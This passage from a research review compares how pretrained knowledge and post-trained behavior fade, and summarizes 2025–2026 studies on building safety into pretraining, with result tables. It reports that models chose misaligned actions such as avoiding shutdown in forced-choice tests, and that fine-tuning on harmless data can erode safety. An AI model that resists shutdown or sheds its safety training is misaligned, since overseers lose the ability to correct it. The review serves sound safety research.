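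The Samsung results are an imperfect comparison of this kind. The news training lowered the chat model's IFEval score but not its MMLU score, but IFEval requires written answers and MMLU doesn't. The score also fell on MMLU-Pro, which requires written answers. News articles also reinforce general knowledge but never contain a user's request. Facts that appeared thousands of times in pretraining also have an advantage over a habit learned at the end.

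Other comparisons are closer but also flawed. In the instruction-vector experiments by Jiang, Li and colleagues, knowledge survived better than the ability to use it as instructed, but the instruction test required both the knowledge and the right format, so a model could fail it in more ways. Ung and colleagues matched the training on safety and ability tasks, but not what the base model already knew about each.

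To compare behavior and knowledge fairly, researchers could teach a model some invented facts and an invented habit at the same stage, with equally many examples, until it was equally reliable at both. They could then train it on ordinary news and check both in its written replies. If the facts and the habit faded at the same rate, the difference usually seen between knowledge and behavior would come from when and how often the model was trained on each, and there would be no reason to think that behavior is shallower. If the habit faded faster, that would show that behavior is easier to remove, but not that post-training had left the underlying base model unchanged.

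### Building safety in earlier

If behavior fades because the model learned it late and briefly, developers could teach it earlier. The elasticity argument of Ji and colleagues also suggests teaching it earlier, since it predicts that a model retains what it learned from the largest body of data. *Safety Pretraining* supported this idea in 2025 with models that kept more of their safety behavior during later fine-tuning, and more evidence has appeared since.

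Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. They then asked each model to choose, as an AI assistant, between two actions, one of which was always tempting but misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown.

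| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics with synthetic documents (%) | Misaligned choices, other topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The researchers gave all the models the same post-training, with more than two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterward, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. So a disposition from pretraining survived extensive post-training, although the documents had taught the model little that we'd call a skill. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training had most of the same effect,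 which suggests that a behavior can last even if it wasn't there from the start.

The effects of pretraining don't always persist, though. After post-training, the model that had read about *misaligned* AI behaved better than the ordinary one. The test also measures only which of two described actions a model picks, not whether it refuses requests, and its choice may not match what it would do. The safety examples in the post-training data were mostly about harmful requests and toxicity, so they gave the ordinary model little training on questions about shutdown or deception.

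In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe" into the pretraining text after every passage of up to about 100 words, so that the model would learn to monitor what it writes. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens this way. After post-training, it was harder to make unsafe than a standard model, including by fine-tuning on harmless data.

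They also built a small artificial world of drugs and effects to find out why removing dangerous text might not be enough. A model that has learned which drugs cause heart failure can use that knowledge to answer someone who wants to cause it, even if no training document presented the information for that purpose. The table shows how often tiny models gave harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning and how well they answered ordinary questions.

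| Pretraining text | Harmful answers after fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers removed | 43.2 | 73.5 |
| All mention of unsafe effects removed | near zero | 53.9 |
| Harmful answers removed, safety verdicts added | 2.2 | 75.0 |

Rewriting the harmful answers as warnings did worse still, at 62.0%. Li and colleagues also put the verdicts into the post-training examples, and the model keeps writing them when it answers, so some of their apparent success could come from post-training or from the check the model runs as it answers. Continued pretraining would be a hard test for this design, because the new raw text would contain no verdicts and the model might stop writing them.

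Pretraining a model on safety data may not be necessary. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes an attempt to transfer the safety of a safety-pretrained model to an ordinary one by on-policy distillation, the method that Thinking Machines used to repair its company assistant. After fine-tuning on math problems, the distilled model kept more of its safety than a version with standard safety post-training, and it was considerably more useful than its teacher. The distilled model also learned its safety behavior after ordinary pretraining, so standard safety training can't be fragile only because it comes late.
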